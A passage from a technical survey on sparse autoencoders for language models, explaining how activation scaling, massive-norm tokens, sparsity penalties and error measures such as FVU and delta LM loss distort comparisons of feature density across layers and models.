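Suppose the ordinary tokens at two layers all have norm 1 and contain the same 200 exponentially distributed coefficients. With no huge tokens, a penalty that puts the cut-off at half the mean coefficient gives an L0 of 121. At the second layer, one token in 100 has a norm of 50, so the root-mean-square norm is $\sqrt{0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 2500} \approx 5.1$, and dividing by it shrinks the ordinary tokens about fivefold. The mean norm is only $0.99 + 0.5 = 1.49$, because it doesn't square the large values.

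| Layer | Scalar | Ordinary norm after scaling | Cut-off ÷ mean coefficient | L0 on ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No huge tokens | Either | 1 | 0.5 | 121 |
| 1% huge tokens | Mean norm | 0.67 | 0.75 | 95 |
| 1% huge tokens | Root-mean-square norm | 0.20 | 2.55 | 16 |

Although 99% of the second layer's tokens are the same as the first layer's, the second layer looks nearly eight times as sparse as the first under one scalar and about a fifth sparser under the other.

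Real layers differ enough for this to matter. When Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens with extreme norms in Qwen3-8B, PC1's share of the variance fell from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7, from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18 and from 75% to 8% at layer 30. These drops imply that the removed tokens had inflated the overall standard deviation at least 18-fold at layer 7, 10-fold at layer 18 and about 2-fold at layer 30. If the true factors are close to these minimums, a scalar computed from all tokens would shrink ordinary tokens much more at the earlier layers, so L0 under a constant penalty would appear to rise with depth.

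Leaving out the start-of-text marker, as Lieberum and colleagues and He and colleagues do, solves the problem in only some models. When Delisle and Tan dropped the first position of each text, PC1's share fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia-1.4B it fell only from 96% to 92%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed above 99%. In Gemma 2 2B it fell from 77% to 67% without the first position and to 15% without any special tokens.

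*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that normalising each block's output, which slows the growth of norms with depth, also suppresses massive activations. Two model families can therefore differ in how much tokens with massive activations distort the scalar, even if their feature density is the same.

Even without extreme tokens, dividing by a scalar leaves the relative spread of norms unchanged, and Naihin and Stambler describe residual-stream norms as heavy-tailed. Suppose every token at one layer has norm 1, while at another half have norm 0.5 and half have norm 1.32, which gives the same root-mean-square norm. Suppose also that each token has 200 exponentially distributed coefficients that scale with its norm, and that a latent is active when its coefficient exceeds twice the mean coefficient at norm 1. Mean L0 is then 27 at the first layer and 24 at the second. These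 means are close, but at the second layer half the tokens have about 4 active latents and the other half about 44.

### Dominant directions and a shared mean

A dominant direction also distorts the reconstruction error, and no scalar can correct this, because FVU doesn't depend on scale. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

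Autoencoders usually reconstruct such a strong direction almost perfectly, so FVU is close to $(1 - w_1)$ times the error on the remaining directions. Delisle and Tan measured an FVU of 0.04% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 4.7% for Gemma 2 2B, using TopK autoencoders at $k = 64$. Outside PC1, Qwen's error was higher than Gemma's (33% against 21%), even though its overall FVU was more than 100 times lower.

The ranking of layers can reverse in the same way. Delisle and Tan also measured the released Gemma 2 9B dictionaries of Lieberum and colleagues. These are three with about 16,000 latents each and similar L0:

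| Layer | L0 | FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 114 | 22.8% | 23.6% |
| 21 | 127 | 18.1% | 28.2% |
| 35 | 122 | 25.1% | 26.3% |

Layer 21 has the lowest error by the usual measure but the highest error when PC1 is excluded. PC1 may carry information that the model uses, so the measure in the last column isn't necessarily the right one. But a claim that the middle layer is easier to reconstruct would depend entirely on one direction out of 3,584.

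Scaling each token to length 1 largely removes the gap. For the same GPT-2 dictionary from Gao and colleagues, the error outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total FVU before scaling but only 1.03 times after it. An FVU computed after per-token scaling therefore cannot be compared with one computed on raw activations.

Context length matters too, because shorter contexts contain a larger share of first tokens. On a released Pythia-160M dictionary, Delisle and Tan found an FVU of 2.4% with 128-token contexts and 11.9% with 2,049-token contexts. Outside PC1, the error was 19% with the shorter contexts and 18% with the longer ones.

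Fixing L0 with TopK does not make the comparison fair either. On ordinary tokens, about 27 of the 64 active latents in Qwen-2.5-7B pointed at least slightly along PC1, compared with about 3 in GPT-2, so Qwen had fewer latents left for everything else. To correct this, Delisle and Tan subtract PC1 before training and add it back to the reconstruction. This lowered the error outside PC1 by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the other models they tested. Whitening lowered the same error by 39% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but raised the total error to 2.4 times the original.

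A large shared mean causes a similar problem. Suppose the mean activation accounts for 60% of a layer's mean squared norm. The decoder bias can reproduce the mean without using any latents. After scaling to unit mean squared norm, the part that varies between tokens has a root-mean-square norm of only $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$, so an L1 penalty is effectively 1.6 times as strong as at a layer with no shared mean. Subtracting the mean before computing the scalar removes this difference.

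Failing to subtract the mean can also inflate explained variance. He et al. divide the squared error by $\lVert x \rVert_2^2$, which includes the mean. If the mean accounts for 60% of the squared norm and the autoencoder leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, their formula gives about 88%, compared with 70% for ordinary explained variance.

### Checks before training

For each layer, the researcher should first compare the median, mean, root-mean-square and maximum norm on the tokens that will train the autoencoder. A root-mean-square norm several times the median is a sign that a few tokens largely determine the scalar. The sample also has to be large enough. In the example where 1% of tokens have huge norms, a calibration sample of 1,000 tokens contains about 10 of them, give or take 3, and this variation changes the root-mean-square norm by about 15% in either direction.

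If there are tokens with huge norms, the researcher can exclude them or compute the scalar from a trimmed average. An exclusion threshold needs testing at every layer. At layers 7 and 18 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the same 0.8% of tokens whether they set the threshold at 5, 10 or 20 times the median norm. At layer 30, the thresholds of 5 and 10 still removed 0.8%, but the threshold of 20 removed none. It is safer to exclude a token from all the layers if it is extreme at any of them, so that every layer uses the same text.

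The evaluation must use the same exclusions as the training. A GPT-2 autoencoder that Delisle and Tan trained without the huge tokens had an FVU of 9% on ordinary tokens and 353% on all tokens, which is worse than always predicting the mean. The measured error also depends on the space in which it is computed. The dictionaries in *ReSAE* learn only the part of each later layer's activations that an earlier layer doesn't linearly predict. On Pythia-1.4B they explained 70–83% of the variance in that remainder and 78–86% of the variance in the original activations.

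For each layer, the researcher should also record the mean's share of the squared norm and PC1's share of the variance. If either varies much between layers, they should subtract the mean before scaling and report the error with and without PC1. For a comparison between model sizes, it helps to convert every penalty to its value at norm 1 and to train the larger model's dictionary under both scaling conventions. If the difference in L0 appears under only one convention, it depends on an untested assumption about feature magnitudes.

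## Setting the sparsity penalty for each layer and model

Once the activations are on a common scale, the researcher still has to choose the sparsity penalty λ. With an L0 penalty, λ works like a price: training keeps a latent active on a token only if it reduces the squared error by at least λ. Let $E$ be the lowest mean squared error that the autoencoder can reach at a given L0. Training minimises the error plus the total price, and at the minimum the two balance:

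$$\min_{\text{L0}}\; \big[E(\text{L0}) + \lambda\,\text{L0}\big] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{dE}{d\,\text{L0}} = -\lambda$$

The measured L0 is the point where the sparsity-error curve has a slope of $-\lambda$. It depends on how fast the error falls as L0 increases at that point, which is different from how many features the layer has.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the same condition for a single JumpReLU latent with threshold $\theta_i$:

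$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = (\Delta_i - \lambda)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the average error added by switching the latent off when its activation is at the threshold, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of tokens at that point. The threshold settles where $\Delta_i = \lambda$. The density determines how sensitive L0 is to λ, so if few tokens lie near the thresholds, even a large change in λ barely changes L0.

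An L1 penalty charges for the total activation instead of the count, so L0 follows from λ only indirectly.

### Why equal penalties can give unequal L0

If activations have unit mean squared norm, $\lambda = 0.001$ means a latent must remove at least 0.1% of the mean squared norm to stay active. This requirement is the same at every layer, but the resulting L0 still depends on the features' relative strengths.

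Suppose two layers each have 100 perpendicular features active per token, and their activations have a mean squared norm of 1. At layer A, every active feature has a strength of 0.1. At layer B, the strengths of the active features follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.071.

| L0 penalty λ | Cut-off | L0 at layer A | L0 at layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | 100 | 49 |
| 0.0081 | 0.09 | 100 | 28 |
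| 0.0144 | 0.12 | 0 | 18 |

Although layers A and B have the same number of features, layer A looks twice as dense as layer B under the lightest penalty and empty under the heaviest.

Real error curves are smoother. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by their GPT-4 autoencoders at each width and each $k$. For 131,072 latents, it gives an FVU of 42% at $k = 32$, 37% at $k = 64$ and 34% at $k = 128$. The slope becomes about 2.3 times shallower each time $k$ doubles, so doubling L0 would require reducing an L0 penalty by the same factor.

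If a second layer has 50% more error than the first at every L0, its curve is also 50% steeper, so the penalty that gives an L0 of 64 at the first layer gives about 90 at the second. If the extra error is instead constant across L0, such as noise that no latent can capture, the two layers have the same slope and therefore the same L0 at a given penalty. A difference in L0 at equal λ therefore indicates which layer benefits more from extra latents.

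L0 is informative about the number of features only if it stays nearly constant over a wide range of λ, as it does at layer A for every penalty below 0.01. Such a plateau suggests a gap between the weakest features and the noise. The JumpReLU autoencoders that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on artificial data showed a plateau. In those that Bussmann and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, cutting λ to a fifth quadrupled L0, so there was no plateau. Without one, the researcher should at least check that the layers keep the same order by L0 at several values of λ.

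### Four ways to choose

| Choice | What the researcher sets | What training determines |
|---|---|---|
| One λ everywhere | λ | L0 and error |
| λ tuned to an L0 target | L0 | λ and error |
| λ tuned for quality | The measure of quality | λ, L0 and error |
| TopK or BatchTopK | L0 | Error |

In the second and fourth rows, L0 is an input, so reporting it as a finding is circular. For example, if a researcher trains TopK autoencoders with $k = 64$ at every layer, feature density is constant with depth because the researcher fixed $k$. Reporting the mean firing rate is also circular, because it equals L0 divided by the dictionary width.

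The circularity is easier to miss when λ is tuned, because a paper may still describe a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a version of their loss that penalises the squared relative distance from a target L0. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use a controller that adjusts λ slightly after every training batch, raising it when L0 is above the target and lowering it when L0 is below. They built it because the relationship between λ and L0 is nonlinear and differs between models.

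With a simple L0 penalty, the λ at which such a controller settles gives the slope of the curve at the target, so papers that tune λ should report it along with the normalisation. For TopK, a researcher can estimate the slope by training at two neighbouring values of $k$. Changing $k$ after training would not work. When Gao and colleagues tried it, the error fell slightly for $k$ just above the training value, then became much worse as $k$ increased further.

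Using released dictionaries can also involve choosing an L0. Lieberum and colleagues swept λ and released several dictionaries per layer, so anyone who uses one per layer has to pick an L0. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, used the dictionaries with descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. For Gemma 2 2B, these have an L0 of 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. The L0 jumps because of which dictionaries were selected, so it can't be used to infer jumps in feature density.

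Balagansky and colleagues paired each latent with its closest counterpart at the next layer and asked a language model whether their descriptions meant the same thing. Almost no pairs matched in the early layers, and the number of matches began to rise only after layer 10. They attribute this mainly to uneven L0 across layers. When they switched to dictionaries with more similar L0, the paired latents predicted the next layer's activations better. But L0 in the original set was between 68 and 77 from layer 5 to layer 10, so uneven L0 probably doesn't explain the poor matches there.

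When λ is tuned for quality, the resulting L0 depends on how quality is measured. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues tested how well single latents predict known properties of a text, such as sentiment or language. Scores rose and then fell as $k$ increased. Simple descriptions of when a latent fires became less accurate as $k$ increased, which favours a low value. Removing a latent affected a narrower set of predicted tokens at higher $k$, which favours a high value, though this trend reversed at $k = 512$.

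Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that SAEBench scores vary so much between runs that detecting small differences can require many runs. If quality is nearly flat between an L0 of 150 and 300, noise alone could make 150 score best at one layer and 300 at the next.

### Settings that may not transfer evenly

An L1 penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every activation, which removes a larger share of a weak feature than of a strong one. Suppose each token activates 25 perpendicular features of strength 0.2 at one layer and 100 of strength 0.1 at another, so both layers have unit squared norm. With $\lambda = 0.1$, each activation loses 0.05. Even if both dictionaries find every feature, shrinkage leaves an error of $25 \times 0.05^2 \approx 6\%$ of the squared norm at the first layer and $100 \times 0.05^2 = 25\%$ at the second. The penalty therefore makes the second layer look four times as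 hard to reconstruct.

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by keeping the same latents active and recalculating their values to minimise the error. The values rose on average in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK ones. This correction closed only part of the gap in error between the two methods, so shrinkage is not the only drawback of an L1 penalty. They also found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a low penalty and then applying a TopK rule or threshold sometimes worked better than training with a higher penalty. The final L0 then depends on the rule applied after training as well as on λ.

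JumpReLU autoencoders avoid shrinkage but add another setting, the bandwidth ε. A tiny change in a threshold has no effect on most tokens, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient from tokens whose values fall within a narrow window of width ε around the threshold. According to Lieberum and colleagues, a large ε gives good sparsity but worse reconstruction, while a small ε makes the estimates so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the dictionary doesn't become sparse. An unsuitable ε at one layer could therefore change that layer's L0 even if λ is the same everywhere.

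Both teams found that $\varepsilon = 0.001$ worked well across layers and sites after scaling to unit mean squared norm. But the window has a fixed width in scaled units, so if a few huge tokens shrink the ordinary activations fivefold, as in the earlier example, the window becomes five times as wide relative to them. Rare features also provide little data for the estimate. Suppose a feature occurs on one token in 10,000 and its strengths are spread evenly over a range of 0.1. A window of 0.001 then catches about 1% of its occurrences, or roughly one occurrence every 240 batches of 4,096 tokens.

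Most recipes also raise λ gradually from zero. This warm-up can affect a comparison if one layer adapts more slowly than another and the slower layer's L0 is still falling when training stops. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the warm-up for their JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B to the first 100 million of 1 billion tokens so that λ would be constant for most of training.

It also matters whether L0 approaches its target from above or below. On their artificial data with 11 active features, they moved L0 gradually to 11 from either 20 or 2. The autoencoder that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong features after 5,000 steps at the correct L0. A normal warm-up approaches from the safer direction because it starts with a weak penalty and a high L0. An automatic controller that temporarily pushes L0 too low at one layer could leave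 lasting errors there.

### Is there a correct L0?

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 can't be set arbitrarily, because an autoencoder with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. Their smallest experiment used five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other.

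A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the first feature's direction, even though training started from the correct dictionary. They mixed in a negative amount of it when the correlation was negative, and the features did not mix when there was no correlation.

A simple case from their proof shows why training leads to the mixture. Suppose there are two perpendicular features of strength 1. Only the first is present on 40% of tokens, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the rest. The autoencoder can use only one latent per token. A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second whenever both are present, which gives an average squared error of 0.4. A latent that combines them in a 60:40 ratio reconstructs neither feature perfectly but lowers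 the average error to 0.15.

They then prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some tokens have more than $k$ active features. The proof assumes perpendicular features and an autoencoder without biases, whose encoder and decoder share weights. Under these assumptions, features should mix whenever they occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. The experiments, which used biases and separate weights, found no mixing between uncorrelated features, so the proof doesn't fully describe ordinary autoencoders.

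In the larger experiment, setting L0 too low did more damage than setting it too high. The experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were especially distorted. At an L0 of 18, the autoencoder also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

Mixing also affects the relationship between λ and L0. As the first section noted, the trained dictionary had an error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, compared with 4.88 for the true features. If both errors are close to zero at an L0 of 11, the error falls by an average of about 0.46 per extra latent for the trained dictionary and 0.81 for the true features. Correlations between features can therefore make the curve of error against L0 shallower, so layers with the same number of features but different correlations could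 have different L0 at the same λ.

#### Finding it without knowing the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy for use on real models, where the true features are unknown. If many latents absorb part of the same feature, their directions become more similar. The proxy is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder columns $w_i$:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(w_i, w_j) \rvert$$

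On the artificial data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. The L0 at which it is lowest can be compared between models of different sizes, but its value can't, because even random directions have an average absolute similarity of about $0.8/\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}$.

They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, with three runs at each L0. As a check, they used sparse probing on more than 100 tasks to test how well a few latents can predict a known property of the text. At both layers, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where $c_{\text{dec}}$ starts to rise sharply. The proxy had a clear minimum on Llama, but on Gemma it was nearly flat over a long range above 200, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. They conclude that the proxy is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding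 an exact optimum.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. The paper recommends an L0 of 200–250 there, whereas most of the open dictionaries it surveyed had an L0 below 100. If the paper is right, studies that use those dictionaries are comparing mixtures of features at every layer.

These results give little evidence that the best L0 differs between layers. On Gemma, probing at layer 5 worked best at an L0 of about 200, close to the 200–250 they recommend for layer 12. But the proxy is too flat at layer 5 to locate a precise optimum, and the compute needed for training limited them to a few layers, so they could easily have missed moderate differences. The similar result for Llama is also weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the two models have residual streams of similar width.

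#### Objections to a single value

The best L0 depends on the dictionary's width as well as the layer. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained only 25 latents on their 50 artificial features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. Real dictionaries are probably also too narrow to represent every feature, so even the best L0 would underestimate the layer's feature density.

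One L0 may not suit every latent in a dictionary either. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, most BatchTopK latents projected more weakly onto typical activations at an L0 of 750 than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a new group of very strong projections also appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others, because BatchTopK applies one threshold to all of them. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which may explain why it did much better than BatchTopK at probing when L0 was high.

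The best L0 also depends on the measure of quality. Balagansky and colleagues used matched latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B to predict the activations at layer 21, and the prediction was best at an L0 of about 70, a third of the value that works best for probing at layers 5 and 12. They suggest that with more than 100 active latents it becomes harder to match all of them accurately.

The true L0 may not be the best setting, even when it is known. The artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* have 16,384 features, of which 34 are active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 of 25 worked well for most types of autoencoder with 4,096 latents. Raising L0 made latents miss their features less often but also fire more often when the features were absent. The best L0 therefore depends partly on which of these errors matters more to the researcher.

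## Comparing at equal L0 or at equal error

Dictionaries from two layers rarely have both the same L0 and the same error, so a researcher has to match one and compare the other. Matching L0 shows how much error remains with $k$ active latents per token, while matching error shows how many latents each dictionary needs to reach that error. A layer with more active features should have higher error at a fixed L0 and need more latents to reach a fixed error, so either result can be evidence that one layer is denser, but the two results can contradict each other.

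### Two curves that cross

Suppose that the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) at two invented layers, P and Q, follows these curves for $k$ between about 10 and 500:

$$E_P(k) = 0.80\,k^{-0.30}, \qquad E_Q(k) = 1.2\,k^{-0.40}$$

Layer Q has more error when $k$ is small but improves faster, and the curves cross near $k = 58$.

| Held equal | Layer P | Layer Q | Layer that looks denser |
|---|---|---|---|
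| L0 = 32 | error 0.283 | error 0.300 | Q |
| L0 = 128 | error 0.187 | error 0.172 | P |
| Error = 0.30 | 26 latents | 32 latents | Q |
| Error = 0.15 | 265 latents | 181 latents | P |
| L0 penalty λ = 0.002 | 40 latents | 50 latents | Q |

Fixing L0 at 32 and fixing the error at 0.15 give different answers about which layer is denser, because the two targets lie on opposite sides of the point where the curves cross. If both targets were on the same side, the two rules would give the same order. Setting equal penalties compares the slopes of the curves instead. Q has the steeper curve at every $k$ below 1,024, so it looks denser under any practical penalty, even where P needs more latents to reach the same error.

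In real dictionaries, the curves of error against L0 for two layers may not cross. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, grouped the released Gemma 2 dictionaries by L0 and found that a higher L0 lowered the error without changing how the error varied with depth. When two curves don't cross, comparisons at equal L0 and at equal error rank the layers the same way.

The two comparisons can still give different sizes for the difference. At an L0 of 128, P's error is only 8% higher than Q's, but P would need 167 latents, or 30% more, to match Q's error. The mismatch is greater when the curve is flatter. On the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, described in the previous section, doubling $k$ from 64 to 128 lowers the error by only about a tenth. A layer with the same curve but 5% more error at every $k$ would need about 87 latents to match the original layer's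 error at 64. One paper could report that this layer is 5% harder to reconstruct, and another could report from the same two curves that it is 36% denser.

### Which comparison is closer to feature density

A simple case favours equal error. Suppose a layer has $K$ perpendicular features of equal strength active on every token, and each latent captures one of them. With $k$ active latents, the error as a share of squared length is $1 - k/K$. For layers with 100 and 200 features, an L0 of 50 leaves errors of 50% and 75%, which differ by a factor of 1.5. At an error of 10%, the layers need 90 and 180 latents, which matches the true ratio of 2 between their feature counts.

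This works only if feature strengths have the same distribution at both layers. Suppose both layers have 100 active features, but the strengths are equal at the first layer and exponentially distributed at the second. The second layer needs far fewer latents to reach the same error, because its strongest features account for most of the squared length.

| Target error | Latents needed, equal strengths | Latents needed, exponential strengths |
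|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 33 |
| 1% | 99 | 65 |

With a stricter error target, L0 includes more of the weak features, which brings both figures closer to 100. But in practice a stricter target also requires a high L0, where dictionaries become less reliable and some of the remaining error may be noise that no latent can capture. It is better to compare the layers at several error targets and check whether the ratio of their L0 values stabilizes as the target gets stricter.

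Equal L0 also has a weakness when $k$ is smaller than the number of active features, because autoencoders then lower their error by mixing correlated features, as described earlier. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that a plot of sparsity against error would therefore lead a researcher to choose a mixed dictionary over the correct one. If $k = 32$ is too low for one layer but high enough for another, mixing also narrows the gap between the layers. A loose error target can cause the same problem, because dictionaries that meet it may also have too few latents.

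### Interpolating between trained dictionaries

With TopK a researcher can set L0 exactly, but with a penalty it usually misses the target somewhat, and no standard method sets the error exactly. The usual solution is to train several dictionaries at each layer and interpolate between them. Error curves are often nearly straight when both axes are logarithmic, so it makes sense to interpolate the logarithms. If dictionaries with L0 values $k_1$ and $k_2$ have errors $E_1$ and $E_2$, the estimate at an L0 of $k$ between them is

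$$\log E(k) = (1-t)\log E_1 + t\log E_2, \qquad t = \frac{\log k - \log k_1}{\log k_2 - \log k_1}$$

To find the L0 at a target error, the researcher solves for $t$ from the errors and then calculates $k$.

The scale used for interpolation can matter more than the difference between layers. Suppose layer P has dictionaries at L0 values of 40 and 160, with errors of 0.265 and 0.175, and layer Q has one at 80 with an error of 0.208. Linear interpolation gives P an error of 0.235 at an L0 of 80, which is 13% above Q's. Interpolating the logarithms of L0 and error gives 0.215, which is P's true value and only 3% above Q's.

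Gao and colleagues join the points with straight lines on logarithmic axes to compare activation functions at an L0 of 128. Zaher and colleagues use a smooth curve that passes through every point without overshooting between them. They tested it by leaving out one dictionary at a time and predicting its error from the others at the same layer and width. The median $R^2$, where 1 means perfect prediction, was 0.998 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.9996 for Gemma 2 9B. However, $R^2$ was 0.95 or lower for 7% of the layer-width combinations in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one, so this test is worth running on every layer.

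Extrapolation is much less safe. Extending the invented curves to an error of 0.10 gives an L0 of 499 for Q and 1,024 for P. In GPT-2 small, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is 768, the figure for P would be too high, because a dictionary containing 768 perpendicular directions and their opposites can rebuild any vector exactly with at most 768 active latents. The true curve must therefore bend down to zero error before $k$ reaches 1,024. Gao and colleagues limit their fitted formula to small $k$ for this reason.

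Autoencoders can start to learn dense latents well before $k$ reaches $d_{\text{model}}$. From about $k = 256$, and especially at 512, some GPT-2 autoencoders learned many latents that fired on a large share of tokens. Such a dictionary resembles a list of the directions with the most variance, so we can learn little about sparse features from its L0. The safe range of L0 also depends on the model, since 256 is a third of $d_{\text{model}}$ in GPT-2 small but a ninth in Gemma 2 2B.

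Curves can also change sharply at low L0. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a study of GPT-2 small, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) interpolated only between L0 values of 50 and 300, because the language model's loss rose steeply below about 50 and they wanted the upper limit to be well below 768. A gap at one end of the range doesn't predict the gap at the other. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, types of autoencoder that differed clearly below an L0 of 100 mostly performed alike between 100 and 500.

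If the target lies outside the range of the trained dictionaries, the researcher should train another dictionary or report a bound, such as "more than 200 latents".

### Errors measured on the activations

An equal-error comparison also depends on the error measure. Raw squared error is the worst choice, because it grows with the scale of the activations. Variance rises 24-fold between layers 5 and 41 of GPT-2 XL, so a squared error equal to 10% of the variance at layer 5 would be only about 0.4% of the variance at layer 41. On a curve like P's, reducing the error 24-fold would take about 40,000 times as many latents.

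FVU corrects for scale but not for the distortion from a dominant direction, and its value also depends on how the errors are averaged. The standard formula divides the total squared error by the total variance, which gives long vectors the most weight. Some papers instead average the relative errors of individual tokens, which gives short vectors much more weight. Suppose one token has a squared length of 100 and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared length of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. Without subtracting the mean, the total error is 10.4% of the total squared length, but the average of the two relative errors is 30%.

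Zaher and colleagues average relative errors over tokens. They found that a few extreme tokens could pull the average far from the median, so they drop the tokens with the highest and lowest 5% of errors and calculate L0 on the remaining tokens. Using the same tokens for both figures matters because otherwise the error and L0 would come from different data. But if the hardest tokens at one layer are hard because they have many active features, trimming removes part of the difference that the researcher wants to measure.

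Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between a vector and its reconstruction. It doesn't depend on the length of either, so extreme norms can't dominate it, but it also doesn't detect shrinkage. A reconstruction that points in the right direction but is 20% too short has a cosine distance of zero and a squared error of 4% of the vector's squared norm.

Cosine distance also depends on the shared mean. Suppose all activation vectors at two layers have the same length, and the mean accounts for 60% of the squared length at one layer and none at the other. At the layer with the nonzero mean, predicting the mean without any latents gives a cosine distance of about 0.23. If the autoencoders leave 30% of the variance unexplained at both layers, the cosine distance is about 0.06 at that layer and 0.16 at the other. Holding cosine distance equal would therefore make the layer with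 zero mean look denser.

Zaher and colleagues checked their relative error against cosine distance and found the same overall pattern across layers. This is good evidence that extreme norms did not produce the pattern. It is weaker evidence that the mean did not produce it, because their relative error divides by each vector's full squared length, which also includes the mean.

### Errors measured on the predictions

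Delta LM loss measures the effect of the reconstruction on the language model, which may ignore some parts of an activation and depend heavily on others. For a small reconstruction error $e = \hat{x} - x$, the change in the prediction at that token, measured by KL divergence, is approximately

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} G\, e, \qquad G = J^{\top}\big(\operatorname{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^{\top}\big)J$$

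Here $\pi$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and $J$ contains the rates at which the scores behind those probabilities change with each coordinate of the activation. Zaher and colleagues discuss the matrix $G$ but don't calculate it for Gemma 2 because of the compute required. Squared error weights all directions equally, while $G$ gives each direction its own weight. If the weights are 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a squared error of 0.01 gives the same FVU in either direction, but changes the prediction by 0.05 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) in the first and by 0.0005 in the second.

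Because $G$ differs between layers, FVU can predict delta LM loss well within a layer and poorly across layers. Gao and colleagues found that when they fixed the layer and L0 and varied only the width, delta LM loss fell with squared error along a clean power law. Across the layers of GPT-2 small at equal L0, they found no clear relationship between the two measures. Delta LM loss got steadily worse with depth, even at the last two layers, where normalised squared error improved.

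The choice of error metric also affects comparisons across sites within a layer. Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVU for the residual stream and the sublayer outputs of Gemma 2, but higher delta LM loss for the residual stream. The sites therefore need roughly similar numbers of active latents to match on FVU, but the residual stream needs more to match on delta LM loss, which makes it look denser.

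Lieberum and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked on its instruction-tuned version. The base dictionaries raised the tuned model's loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the tuned model itself, but compared less favorably on FVU. They suggest, as one explanation, that tuning adds chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, the base dictionaries would lack some of the tuned model's features, which would raise FVU, but would still cover most of what the model uses to predict text, which would keep delta LM loss low.

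Even at one layer, the number of latents needed for a given delta LM loss depends on the autoencoder's training objective. Braun and colleagues trained three kinds of autoencoder on layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The standard kind minimised the error in the activations, the end-to-end kind minimised the change in the model's predictions, and the third kind also penalised errors in later layers' activations. They then picked one of each kind with similar delta LM loss.

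| Training objective | L0 | Delta LM loss |
|---|---|---|
| Activation error | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 |

The standard dictionary needed 2.5 times as many latents as the end-to-end one for the same layer of the same model. Braun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that standard training uses latents on directions that have little effect on predictions. If more latents are wasted this way at one layer than another, standard dictionaries matched on delta LM loss will differ in L0 even if the model uses equally many features at both layers. The end-to-end dictionary also had a much higher activation error at every later layer, so a comparison based on squared error would have favoured the standard one.

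The last two rows show the risk of matching only approximately. The dictionary with an L0 of 36.8 uses a third more active features than the one with 27.5, but its delta LM loss is also 13% lower. Over the full curves, the two methods needed about the same L0 to reach the same loss.

Delta LM loss also needs careful sampling. Lieberum and colleagues found it too noisy to show reliably how it changed with a token's position. Among the kinds of text they tested, it was lowest on a set of mathematics problems and highest on multilingual records of the European Parliament. Every layer should therefore process the same tokens. Two models may split the same passage into different numbers of tokens, which affects both loss and L0. If one model uses 1,000 tokens and the other 1,300, a rise of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 100 nats for the first and 130 for the second. Matching the loss per character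 is fairer, as is reporting the number of active latents per character alongside L0.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

If $\Delta$ is the delta LM loss and $Z$ is the rise in loss from setting the activation to zero, the loss recovered score from the first section is

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{Z}$$

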